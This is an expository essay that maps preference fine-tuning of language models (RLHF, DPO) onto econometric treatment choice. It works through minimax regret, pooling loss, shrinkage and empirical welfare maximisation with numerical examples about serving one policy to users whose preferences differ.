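# Preference fine-tuning as a treatment choice: what one model policy can guarantee to users who differ

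## How is fine-tuning a model like choosing a treatment?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Further training then makes it useful to the people who ask it questions. In one part of that training, called preference fine-tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind they chose. The result is a *policy*, a rule π that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The developer usually then serves one policy to everybody, including people whose choices would have differed.

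Economists have long studied a similar decision. For example, a health service may have trial results for a few hundred patients and must decide how to treat everyone with the condition. The data are limited, and because patients respond differently, any rule will suit some better than others. The branch of econometrics that studies such decisions is called *treatment choice*, and it has exact measures of how much welfare a decision loses. How well these measures apply to language models depends on the details of both problems.

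### From comparisons to a policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides into three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on examples of good answers to get a starting policy. Second, that policy generates pairs of answers to each prompt, human labellers mark the better answer in each pair, and the developer fits a *reward model* to their marks. A reward model is a network that scores any answer to any prompt. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score highly.

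The reason for asking people to compare answers is practical. Many qualities, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single correct answer for a model to imitate, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But the developer must then turn wins and losses into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Under it, a person who gets utility u(a) from answer a and u(b) from answer b prefers a with probability

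σ(β × (u(a) − u(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal utility, the person is equally likely to choose either, and as the gap widens, the probability that they choose the better answer rises towards 1. The number β is the person's *choice sharpness*. Their choices are nearly random when β is close to zero, and they almost always pick the better answer when β is very large, even if the difference is slight.

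RLHF applies this formula with a single reward function r for all labellers (β disappears into the scale of r) and looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. That is the r that minimises

−Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

where x is the prompt and the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. Economists will recognise the method. It is the binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes, a model they routinely use to infer what people want from what they choose. Only differences in reward enter the formula. Raising the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount changes no probability, so comparisons leave the level of the reward undetermined.

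The last phase maximises

expected reward of π − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, usually the starting policy from the first phase. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Theorists sometimes replace the penalty with a hard limit τ on the divergence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the two formulations are equivalent.

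The policy that maximises the penalised objective has an explicit form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer y starts from its reference probability and moves up or down according to its reward. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, begins from this equation and turns it round. Solving for the reward gives λ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula that term cancels, since only differences count. What remains is the probability of each recorded choice as a function of the policy, so the developer can fit the policy to the comparisons directly with an ordinary classification loss. DPO thus merges the second and third steps into one, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight λ, which invites confusion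 with choice sharpness.)

Developers still use both routes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning with a public reward model, which scores new answers from the policy rather than a fixed dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines two other open recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which use DPO after supervised fine-tuning and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *WildTrace* (2026) describes these three methods as typical of current practice.

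The theory of user preferences does not apply to all fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that practitioners often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work with checkable results. Preference data also does not always come from people. OLMo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which a larger model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. Such pairs rely on a rule of thumb about which model writes better and contain no information about how users differ. The analogy with treatment choice is strongest when people compare the answers and disagree about which is better.

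### The planner's problem

*Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response* (Manski, 2005) introduces treatment choice with two examples of a *planner*, a physician who must treat a population of patients and a judge who must sentence a population of offenders. Each member of the population has a response function, which gives the person's *potential outcomes*, the outcomes they would have under each available treatment. We can observe only one of these per person, because when a patient takes one drug, we don't see how they would have fared on another.

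The planner also sees some *covariates* for each person, such as age, test results or a criminal record, and cannot tell apart two people whose covariates are the same. So a *treatment rule* assigns each covariate value either to one treatment or to a mixture, in which, say, 70% of such people get the first treatment and the rest the second, at random. The welfare of a rule z is a population mean:

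W(z) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_t z(t, x) E[u(t) | x].

Here P(x) is the share of people with covariates x, z(t, x) is the share of those people who get treatment t, and u(t) is the welfare a person derives from t (for a patient, perhaps health minus the cost of care). A planner who knew all the means in this formula would give each covariate group the treatment with the highest mean. Real planners instead have data on a study population, so they also need a function that turns the data into a rule. The statistician Abraham Wald allowed this function to be any mapping from data to action.

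Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, analyzes in general terms the choice between watching a patient at risk of a disease and treating that patient aggressively at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that aggressive treatment always prevents the disease but is unpleasant, so that welfare under it is 0.8. Under surveillance, welfare is 1 for a patient who stays healthy and 0.2 for one who falls ill. Surveillance is then better if the probability of illness is below (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. Choosing surveillance for a patient with a 30% risk is a small mistake, since it lowers expected welfare from 0.80 to 0.76. For a patient with a 90% risk, the same mistake lowers it by 0.52. A conventional hypothesis test limits how often errors occur but ignores how much welfare is lost with each one, which is one of Manski's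 reasons for thinking such tests a poor guide to treatment.

### Matching the terms

The correspondence runs as follows.

| Treatment choice | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Planner | Developer |
| Patient | User |
| Treatment | A response to a prompt, or a whole policy |
| Covariates | The prompt, and whatever the developer knows about the user |
| Outcome and its welfare | The utility a user gets from a response |
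| Treatment rule | Policy |
| Trial data | Comparison data |
| Heterogeneous treatment effects | User types with different utilities |

Parts of the table have already appeared in other papers. Liu and colleagues suggest that statisticians read a prompt as a covariate. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives custom instructions, settings and the model's saved memory of earlier conversations as examples of what a developer may know about the user. *User types*, groups of people who share the same utilities, come from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025). Econometricians also use the word "policy" for a treatment rule, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) treats the two terms as interchangeable.

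*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) comes closest to a full mapping. It treats the texts shown to a labeller as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Every labeller has a potential label for each pair they might have seen, and differences between labellers are heterogeneous treatment effects. The aim is a reward model that still predicts well on texts outside its training data. For a question about welfare, the label is the wrong outcome, because a user of the finished model doesn't judge a pair but receives one answer and gets some good or harm from it. Gölz and colleagues do measure welfare, by users' average utility, though they draw on voting theory. Reading their utilities as the u(t) of Manski's planner goes beyond both papers.

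The treatment can be either the response or the whole policy, and the choice makes little difference. If the treatment is the response, the policy divides the people who send a given prompt among the possible responses. If it is the whole policy, the developer is like a government that adopts one national guideline. Both readings give the same average welfare, because the utility a user expects from a policy is the average utility of its responses, weighted by their probabilities.

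The match is looser elsewhere, especially in the data. An ordinary trial records how each patient fared under one treatment, such as a twenty-point fall in blood pressure. A preference comparison gives information about two potential outcomes at once, because the labeller sees both answers, but it records only which answer the labeller preferred, not by how much. Brodkey and colleagues' learner never observes a utility, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the loss of information about how strong a preference is as the drawback of pairwise data.

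Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, uses *as-if optimisation* for the common practice of estimating a model and then acting as though the estimate were correct. RLHF fits this description closely when it pools the judgements of many people. The developer estimates one reward function, which amounts to assuming one set of preferences, and then optimises against it, with the KL penalty as the only hedge. Gölz and colleagues call the person whom such a reward function describes a "mythical user". Manski does not discuss language models, but his advice on as-if rules applies directly to RLHF. He recommends judging them by how they perform in every state of the world that might be true, including states in which the underlying model is false. For RLHF, the model is false in populations whose members disagree.

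Fine-tuning also differs from a trial in scale. A trial compares a handful of treatments and gives each to many people, while a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and often at most one person has judged any given pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that a reward model can generalise only if a modest set of underlying features, such as conciseness or factual correctness, captures whatever people care about in a text. Welfare theorists mostly avoid this problem. Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. both fix one prompt and a finite list of candidate answers, so they don't address how preferences on one prompt relate to preferences on another.

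A *fractional rule* gives each treatment to a share of people or, in a language model, each response with some probability. *Improving on a Lottery* (Fang, Ridder and Xie, 2025) cites real examples of such rules, including lotteries for American work visas, public health insurance in Oregon and places in oversubscribed schools. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) considers fractional rules of little practical use because it is hard to imagine a policymaker assigning an intervention to a whole population at random, but the lotteries show that this is too strong as a general claim. A language model already samples its answers, so it needs no new mechanism to follow a fractional rule.

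Fang and colleagues derive the RLHF formula from a treatment-choice problem. Their planner maximises mean outcomes minus λ times the KL divergence from an existing lottery, and the unrestricted solution is the same exponential adjustment of the reference probabilities. The planner stays close to the lottery to keep its legitimacy or to go on learning from randomised data, while the developer stays close to the reference policy because they distrust the reward model far from it. Without the penalty, the objective is linear in the treatment probabilities, so the best rule typically gives everyone with the same covariates the same treatment.

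Two of Manski's simplifying assumptions also fit fine-tuning poorly. He assumes that the people in the study resemble the people to be treated. Paid labellers may not resemble users, and users who judge responses to their own prompts introduce confounding. He also assumes that the planner decides once, but developers in production keep revising their preference data and reward models.

### A brief answer and a detailed one

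In a small example, one prompt has two candidate answers, one brief and one detailed. There are two types of user, whose utilities are measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Share of users | Brief answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Type 2 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average welfare | | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Most users prefer the brief answer, but the detailed one has higher average utility because type 2 users gain 0.8 from it and type 1 users lose only 0.2. Averaging assumes that a tenth of a point is worth the same to both types. Anyone who takes mean utility as the goal must make a similar assumption, and Manski does not insist that the utilitarian view is right in every setting.

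A policy that gives the detailed answer with probability p has average welfare 0.40 + 0.20p, so the best single policy always gives it and reaches 0.60. A KL penalty keeps the policy below that level. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the developer knows the two averages, and λ is 0.1. The formula above multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.88 and average welfare to 0.58. If the developer could recognise the types and give each its preferred answer, average welfare would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

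The developer sees users' choices but not these utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a choice sharpness of 5, a type 1 user picks the brief answer 73% of the time and a type 2 user picks the detailed answer 98% of the time. The developer usually can't tell which type of user made each choice.

### Regret and its benchmarks

*Regret* is the welfare of the best policy under a stated benchmark minus the welfare of the policy chosen. The number means little without its benchmark. A developer who always serves the brief answer has a regret of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 against the best single policy and 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 against a policy that gives each type its favourite. The always-detailed policy has regrets of 0 and 0.12 on the same two benchmarks. The 0.12 is what Manski's 2005 book calls the value of observing a covariate, here the user's type.

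Other benchmarks are possible. Gölz and colleagues compare a policy only with others that stay within the KL limit τ, so a cautious policy can look good just because the limit excludes better ones. A policy that adapts to its users may beat the best single policy and so have negative regret against that benchmark.

So far the utilities and the shares of the two types have been known. Usually they are not, and regret then varies with the *state of the world*, the planner's term for everything that matters and remains uncertain. Suppose the developer cannot tell whether type 2 makes up 40% of users or only 10%. In the second state the brief answer averages 0.55 and the detailed one 0.45. Measured against the best single policy in each state, the regrets are these:

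| | Type 2 is 40% | Type 2 is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always detailed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The *minimax-regret* criterion picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here, that is the detailed answer. The criterion doesn't require probabilities for the states. When the choice depends on a random sample, regret in a given state is averaged over the possible samples. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that, for a choice between two options, this average equals the probability of choosing wrongly times the welfare lost. If three samples in ten would lead the developer to choose the brief answer in the first state, where that choice loses 0.20 in welfare, regret there is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06.

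Wald developed the general theory of decisions from sample data between 1939 and 1950, and Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret criterion in 1951. Econometricians were slow to take up these ideas. Trygve Haavelmo, one of the founders of their field, knew Wald well, but his successors concentrated on estimation and left the decision itself to others. The modern literature on treatment choice starts with Manski (2004). *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* applied minimax regret to data from randomised experiments and bounded the largest regret of rules that use more or fewer covariates.

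*Group regret* is what one group loses compared with the policy that would be best for that group. It is separate from regret over states and arises even when the state is known. Under the always-detailed policy, type 1 users lose 0.2 each and type 2 users lose nothing. Under the always-brief policy, type 2 users lose 0.8 each and type 1 users lose nothing. Weighting these losses by the groups' shares gives the earlier regrets against the favourite-for-each benchmark, 0.12 and 0.32. "Maximum regret" can therefore mean the worst case over states or the worst case over groups, and the two need different remedies. Better data can narrow down the states, but they don't help a developer who already knows every utility in the example and must still serve one policy to all users. Mixing the two policies doesn't remove group regret either, because both types then lose something.

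## What does one policy for everyone lose, and when is there enough data to tell users apart?

In the example of the brief and the detailed answer, serving the two types separately would recover the 0.12 in average welfare that the best single policy loses. But if the developer has to estimate the utilities, splitting the data by type leaves fewer observations for each estimate. To isolate this trade-off, suppose for now that the developer knows each rater's type and that users rate their utility directly, between 0 and 1, instead of comparing answers.

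### The price of pooling

Manski's 2004 paper studies what he calls *conditional empirical success* rules. The planner sorts people into groups, calculates the mean outcome of each treatment within each group, and gives the group whichever treatment has the higher mean. The groups may be fine, with one for each type, or coarse, with several types pooled. In a coarse group, the planner weights each type's mean by that type's share of the group.

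Manski derived a limit on the regret of any such rule, which Opocher's review states for two treatments. The benchmark is the policy that gives every type its best treatment. Whatever the true utilities are, regret is at most

M Σ_g P(g) ρ(g) + 0.303 M Σ_g P(g) √( Σ_x P(x | g)² (1/N_1x + 1/N_0x) ).

Here M is the length of the outcome scale, which is 1 for our ratings. P(g) is the share of the population in group g, and P(x | g) is the share of that group that is type x. N_1x and N_0x are the numbers of type x people who tried each of the two treatments. The constant 0.303 is 1/(2√e).

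The remaining quantity, ρ(g), measures how evenly the types in a pooled group can be divided into two camps. It is the smaller camp's share of the group under the most even division. If a group contains three types with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the most even division separates the first type from the other two, so ρ(g) is 0.3. It is 0 if the group contains only one type, and it can never exceed 0.5.

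The part of the formula with ρ is the *pooling loss*. It is an upper bound on how far the best pooled policy falls short of treating each type separately, and more data does not reduce it because it does not depend on sample size. The rest is *estimation error*, which shrinks towards zero as the samples grow.

With our two types in one group, ρ is 0.4, so pooling can lose up to 0.40. The loss is that large if type 1 users get 1 from the brief answer and 0 from the detailed one, and type 2 users get the reverse. A single policy then averages at most 0.60, while separate policies average 1. The actual loss in our example is only 0.12. When two types disagree, we can calculate the best single policy's loss by multiplying each type's share by how much it gains from getting its favourite answer instead of the other, and taking the smaller product. One policy for everyone therefore loses little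 on average if the users who prefer the other answer are few or only slightly prefer it.

The ceiling of half the scale applies only to a choice between two treatments. Suppose ten equally common types each get 1 from a different answer and 0 from the other nine. Any single policy then averages 0.1 and loses 0.9. A language model can give a huge number of answers, so in principle a single policy could lose nearly the whole scale.

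### How many ratings are enough?

Separate rules have no pooling loss, but their estimation error is larger. Manski's sufficient condition for using the finer groups is that the separate rules' estimation error be smaller than the pooled rule's pooling loss. If each type gives N ratings of each response, their estimation error is at most 0.303 × √(2/N). This bound is 0.43 with one rating, which is above the pooling loss of 0.40, and 0.30 with two. So two ratings per response per type, or eight in all, are enough to give the separate rules the smaller maximum regret.

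This number is surprisingly small because pooling the same eight ratings would lower the limit on estimation error only from 0.30 to 0.22, and could itself cause a loss of 0.40. Estimation error is also less harmful than it sounds. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sample mean can stray far from the truth. If one response is better by δ, a sample ranks the two wrongly with probability at most exp(−Nδ²), so the expected loss is at most δ × exp(−Nδ²). Mistakes therefore become rarer as the loss from each one grows. With two ratings, the worst case is a gap of 0.5, where the expected loss is at most 0.30. In the 2003 working-paper version, Manski concluded from his numerical results that the usual practice in treatment choice makes too little use of covariates.

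But the condition compares two worst cases, which may arise in different states of the world, so it doesn't guarantee that separate rules are better in the state the developer is actually in. Suppose each rating is a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the probability of a thumbs up equals the rater's utility, and a coin toss settles ties. With eight ratings of our two answers, the separate rules have an expected regret of about 0.05 and the pooled rule about 0.17. If both types instead get 0.4 from the brief answer and 0.6 from the detailed one, the same answer is best for everyone, and the pooled rule has slightly lower regret, about 0.06 against 0.07.

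Nor does the condition promise that separate rules do well. A maximum regret of 0.30 is poor on a scale from 0 to 1. To bring the limit down to 0.05, the developer needs 74 ratings per response per type, and for 0.01 the number is 1,840. These requirements apply to every type, so the total grows in proportion to the number of types:

| Types | Total ratings for a regret of at most 0.05 | Total ratings for a regret of at most 0.01 |
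|---|---|---|
| 2 | 296 | 7,360 |
| 10 | 1,480 | 36,800 |
| 100 | 14,800 | 368,000 |
| 1,024 | 151,552 | 3,768,320 |

Ten yes-or-no facts about a user define 1,024 types, and each further fact doubles the number. The table also covers only one prompt with two candidate answers. If the developer divides a fixed total budget equally among the types, the limit on regret rises with the square root of the number of types.

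The threshold is also higher when one type is a small minority. If type 2 made up only 5% of users, pooling could lower average welfare by at most 0.05, and Manski's condition would require 74 ratings per response per type instead of two. Each type 2 user might still lose a lot, even though the average loss is small.

All of this assumes that the developer can recognise a user's type. If the developer has to guess and is right 80% of the time for both types, giving each user the favourite answer of their guessed type averages 0.63, which recovers only about a quarter of the 0.12. Guessing doesn't help if it is right less than about 73% of the time, because enough of the users who look like type 1 are really type 2 that the detailed answer still has the higher average among them.

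In *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, Opocher (2026) studies this problem with estimated traits in place of guessed types. He measures regret against an oracle that sees the true trait. A noisy measure of the trait improves the worst case only if the trait explains enough of the variation in treatment effects to outweigh the added estimation error and the more complex rules. He applies the theory to a cash-transfer experiment in rural India, where small entrepreneurs ranked one another's business skill. Using the rankings to target the transfers raised average welfare by a few per cent. The experiment averaged five people's rankings of each entrepreneur, but Opocher estimates that on a small budget it would be better to average two people's rankings and spend the savings on a larger sample. A developer makes a similar choice between learning more about each labeller and recruiting more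 labellers.

### Should a group have to prove that it is different?

*Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (Hirano and Porter, 2006) gives a strong argument against cautiously keeping one policy for everyone and making an exception for a group only when a statistical test shows that the group prefers something else.

Hirano and Porter study treatment choice in large samples. If one treatment is better by a fixed amount, any reasonable rule will eventually select it, so this case can't separate good rules from bad ones. To keep the choice difficult, they let the difference between the treatments shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. In the limit, the planner's problem is to see a single draw from a normal distribution with a known variance and decide whether the distribution's mean is above or below zero. Following the sign of the draw minimizes maximum regret. In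 the original problem, this corresponds to estimating the treatment effect as efficiently as the data allow and choosing the treatment estimated to be better, however slight the advantage.

The largest regret under this rule is about 0.17 standard errors of the estimate. A one-sided test at the 5% level keeps the default unless the estimate is at least 1.64 standard errors. Its largest regret is about 0.84 standard errors, five times as much, because it often keeps the default when the alternative is moderately better.

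Hirano and Porter show that Manski's group-by-group rules are optimal in their sense when there are finitely many groups and the distribution of outcomes is essentially unrestricted. For fine-tuning, this means that a developer with plenty of data on one type of user can give that type its own policy without a statistically significant result. If an extra policy is expensive to train and maintain, the developer can subtract that cost from the estimated gain and add the policy only if the result is positive. With large samples, the normal approximation also lowers the earlier data requirement. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a maximum regret of 0.01 takes about 145 ratings per response per type rather than 1,840.

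Hirano and Porter's result covers the worst case only among states where the treatments are almost equally good, and they warn that the best rule by this local criterion may not be the best over all states. The result also requires that unlimited data would reveal the treatment effect. Ratings meet this requirement, but comparisons may not.

### Users who have nothing in common

Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, derives the exact minimax-regret rule for small samples. When both treatments have the same number of yes-or-no outcomes, it is Manski's rule with a coin toss for ties. The rule changes if each person in the sample is assigned to a treatment by coin toss, because the groups may then differ in size. The planner now scores each treatment by subtracting half its trials from its successes, and chooses the one with the higher score. Suppose both of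 the two people who tried the detailed answer liked it, and seven of the ten who tried the brief answer liked it. The detailed answer scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the brief one 7 − 5 = 2, so the planner chooses the brief answer even though everyone who tried the detailed one liked it.

Stoye's result on covariates bears more directly on the choice between one policy and several. If the developer assumes nothing about how the utilities of different types are related, ratings from type 2 users give no information about type 1 users, and the exact minimax-regret rule chooses each type's policy from that type's ratings alone. Pooling is then never optimal, even when the sample is too small to meet Manski's condition. The result also requires that the developer be free to give each type any policy, as *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) makes clear. Rules chosen from a restricted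 class need a different theory.

Taken literally, this result has an absurd consequence when a covariate is continuous. No two people share the same value, so each new user belongs to a group with no data. The minimax-regret rule then assigns everybody an answer by coin toss, regardless of the sample. If the developer already knows the welfare that a given kind of user gets from the standard answer, the rule offers the untested answer with a probability of one minus that welfare. For example, users who are known to get 0.7 from the standard answer receive the untested one 30% of the time, whatever other users thought of it.

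The coin toss is optimal because worst-case regret ignores how well the alternatives do outside their worst cases. A coin toss between two answers loses at most 0.5, which happens when everyone gets 1 from one answer and 0 from the other. A pooled rule with unlimited data can also lose 0.5, because a continuous trait can divide users into two equal camps with opposite tastes, which makes ρ 0.5. So in the worst case, even knowing the averages perfectly is no better than tossing a coin. In our example, however, the coin toss averages 0.50 and the always-detailed policy averages 0.60.

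Language models are close to the continuous case. Hardly any two users have the same conversation history, and many prompts are unique, so a developer who put every user and prompt in a separate group would have almost no data in any group. Reward models avoid this by generalising across prompts and people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that such generalisation rests on an assumption about what people and prompts have in common. Stoye's theorem suggests the same, although it concerns treatment choice.

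### Between one policy and many

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, calls the consequence of unrestricted covariates a "pathological result" and investigates a remedy, which is to assume that a covariate can change a treatment's outcome only by a limited amount. In one version, the mean welfare from a given treatment differs between any two groups by at most κ. The minimax-regret rule then pools everyone if κ is small enough compared with the noise in the data, and keeps the groups separate if κ is large enough.

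For intermediate values the exact rule is unknown, as Ishihara and Kurisu (2022), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, point out. They propose a compromise for this range. Let θ̂_k be the estimated effect in group k, such as the amount by which its mean rating of the detailed answer exceeds its mean rating of the brief one, and let θ̄ be the average of these estimates over all groups. Their rule gives group k the detailed answer if

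w θ̂_k + (1 − w) θ̄ ≥ 0.

A weight w of 1 treats the groups separately, and a weight of 0 pools them. A weight in between pulls a group's noisy estimate towards the average, which reduces the noise but adds bias if the group differs from the average. Computing the best weights exactly is difficult when there are many groups, so Ishihara and Kurisu choose each weight to minimise an upper bound on maximum regret.

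In their version, κ is the furthest that any group's true effect can lie from the average effect. Suppose that every group's estimate has the same standard error σ and that there are very many groups. The shrinkage rule then has a smaller maximum regret than both pooling and full separation if κ is between 0.34σ and 0.75σ. Above 0.75σ, it becomes the same as full separation. With fewer groups, the range in which they can prove that shrinkage beats both is narrower, and below about eleven groups there is no such range.

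With N ratings per response from each type, σ is at most about 0.71/√N. If there are many types and no type's effect is more than 0.1 from the average, the rule stops borrowing from other types once each type has about 29 ratings per response. In our example, the effects are −0.2 and 0.8, each 0.5 from their average of 0.3, a difference large enough to justify treating the types separately almost from the start.

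κ is hard to choose. Ishihara and Kurisu cite earlier results showing that such a choice cannot be made automatically from the data, so the planner has to judge how different people can be. They do show that it is safer to set κ too high than too low. If the standard errors are similar across groups, a planner who sets κ too high never has a larger maximum regret than the separate rule. If κ is set too low, maximum regret can exceed the separate rule's, and when the true κ is twice the assumed one, the guarantee is only that it will be no more than three times as large.

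Shrinkage also lets a developer pool everyone's ratings and still train a separate policy for each type of user. Ishihara and Kurisu extend the method to pull each group's estimate towards a prediction based on the group's characteristics instead of towards the overall average. A reward model shared by all users, with a modest correction for each type, would follow the same principle, but their theorems cover only a choice between two treatments.

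### Are the worst cases realistic?

Critics of minimax regret object that it makes real choices depend on far-fetched states of the world. Opocher acknowledges that the states used to prove a regret bound tight are often degenerate and would be implausible in practice. The pooling loss of 0.40, for example, occurs only if every type 2 user gets the maximum from one answer and nothing from the other. Few pairs of answers that a developer would seriously consider differ that much.

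We can test how much depends on such states by ruling them out. Suppose that, for both types, the two answers differ in mean utility by at most 0.3. The pooling loss is then at most 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and Manski's condition requires 13 ratings per response per type instead of two. If the difference is at most 0.1, it requires 115. The objection is therefore right that no developer should take the figure of two ratings as a practical guide, but the reasoning behind the figure still holds, and the required numbers are still modest for a handful of types. The rule that ignores the data is much less robust, because it depends on states in which almost identical users have unrelated preferences. It no longer follows once we assume that similar people have somewhat similar tastes.

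Minimax regret can also look strange once the data are in. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) examines cases in which it withholds a treatment despite statistically significant evidence for it. Stoye's rule for samples divided by coin toss can do this. If all ten people who tried the detailed answer liked it, and 510 of the 1,000 who tried the brief answer liked that, the scores are 5 and 10, and the rule chooses the brief answer. Coin tosses almost never produce such a lopsided sample, so a bad decision here barely affects regret averaged over all possible samples, but it still matters to a developer who has this one.

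One alternative in the same paper minimises the largest regret only over treatment effects inside a confidence set, the range of values that the data leave plausible. The resulting rule provides the treatment whenever a rule based on a hypothesis test would. Opocher similarly suggests recomputing the worst case after seeing the data. A developer who already has ratings could compare one shared policy with several separate ones in this way, but would lose the guarantee that minimax regret gives before any data are collected.

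## What do regret bounds promise when only some policies are allowed?

Stoye's theorem implies that a planner should ignore the data when a covariate is continuous, because it assumes the planner can treat each person differently from everyone else. Few planners have that freedom, since laws, budgets and practical limits rule out most of the policies they could imagine. If the permitted policies are simple enough, a planner can learn a good one from a modest sample even with continuous covariates, although "good" then means good compared with the other permitted policies.

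### Where the restrictions come from

*Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) gives several reasons for restricting a treatment rule. Ambulance crews need a rule they can apply in the field, such as a short decision tree. A website that must respond at once may need a simple lookup table. Treatment may be too expensive to give to everyone who would benefit, and fairness may require the planner to ignore some traits.

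Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* that even if a planner deletes sex from the data, covariates correlated with it can still produce different treatment for men and women. They therefore remove the correlation from the covariates before fitting a decision tree. In Swiss data on job programmes for the unemployed, this lowered average employment chances only slightly, though some kinds of jobseeker gained and others lost.

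A developer who fine-tunes one model for everyone also chooses from a restricted set of policies. The policy can't depend on a user's type if the model never observes that type. A KL limit excludes policies that are too far from the reference policy, and the network can represent only some of the possible mappings from prompts to responses.

### Choosing the policy with the highest estimated welfare

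In *Who should be treated?*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) study *empirical welfare maximisation*, a direct way to choose from a restricted set of policies. The planner estimates the welfare of every permitted policy from the same data and adopts the one with the highest estimate.

This means estimating the welfare of policies that nobody has tried. Suppose the developer shows each rater one answer, choosing the detailed one with probability e(x) and the brief one otherwise, where x stands for the rater's covariates. Let D_i be 1 if rater i saw the detailed answer and 0 if not, and let Y_i be their rating. A policy π sets π(x) to 1 if people with covariates x should get the detailed answer and to 0 if they should get the brief one. Its estimated welfare is

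Ŵ(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [ π(X_i) D_i Y_i / e(X_i) + (1 − π(X_i)) (1 − D_i) Y_i / (1 − e(X_i)) ].

A rating counts only if the rater saw the answer that π would have given them, and it gets more weight if they were unlikely to see that answer. Suppose ten raters each had a 20% chance of seeing the detailed answer, and the two who saw it rated it 0.4 and 0.9. Each of those ratings gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimated welfare of always giving the detailed answer is 5 × (0.4 + 0.9)/10 = 0.65.

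The method needs *overlap*: people with any given covariates must have had a real chance of seeing either answer. Formally, e(x) must lie between some positive number κ and 1 − κ. If some people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the detailed answer, each of their ratings of it would be weighted a thousandfold, and the estimate would be mostly noise. Among people with the same covariates, the answer they saw must also be unrelated to how much they would have liked either answer. A randomised experiment satisfies both conditions by design.

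Let Δ be the largest error in the estimated welfare of any permitted policy. The planner adopts the policy with the highest estimate, which is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best permitted policy. Neither estimate is off by more than Δ, so the planner's regret is at most 2Δ. Δ is small in a large sample if there are only a few policies to compare. When there are a great many, some will by luck look much better than they are, and the planner is likely to adopt one of them. The bound therefore depends on how varied the permitted policies are.

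The usual measure of this variety is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. A set of policies *shatters* a group of users if, for every way of dividing them into those who get the detailed answer and those who get the brief one, some policy in the set makes that division. The VC dimension v is the largest number of users that the set can shatter. For example, suppose every permitted policy gives the detailed answer to users whose messages average more than c words, and the developer may choose any c. These policies can shatter one user but not two, because no cutoff gives the detailed answer to the user with shorter messages and the brief answer to the other. So v is 1, even though there are infinitely many cutoffs.

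If the policy compares a weighted sum of d covariates with a threshold, v is d + 1. For a developer who knows ten yes-or-no facts about each user, v is 11 if the policy uses such a sum and 1,024 if it treats each of the 1,024 combinations separately.

For outcomes on a scale of length M, Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that the expected regret of empirical welfare maximisation is at most

C × (M/κ) × √(v/n),

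where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The benchmark is the best policy in the permitted set. They also prove that, once n is at least 16v, no method can guarantee a regret below about 0.03M√(v/n), so nobody can improve on the rate √(v/n) without further assumptions. Halving the bound takes four times as much data. Treating the 1,024 combinations separately takes about 93 times as much data as the score does for the same bound, although the best separate policy may be better than the best score.

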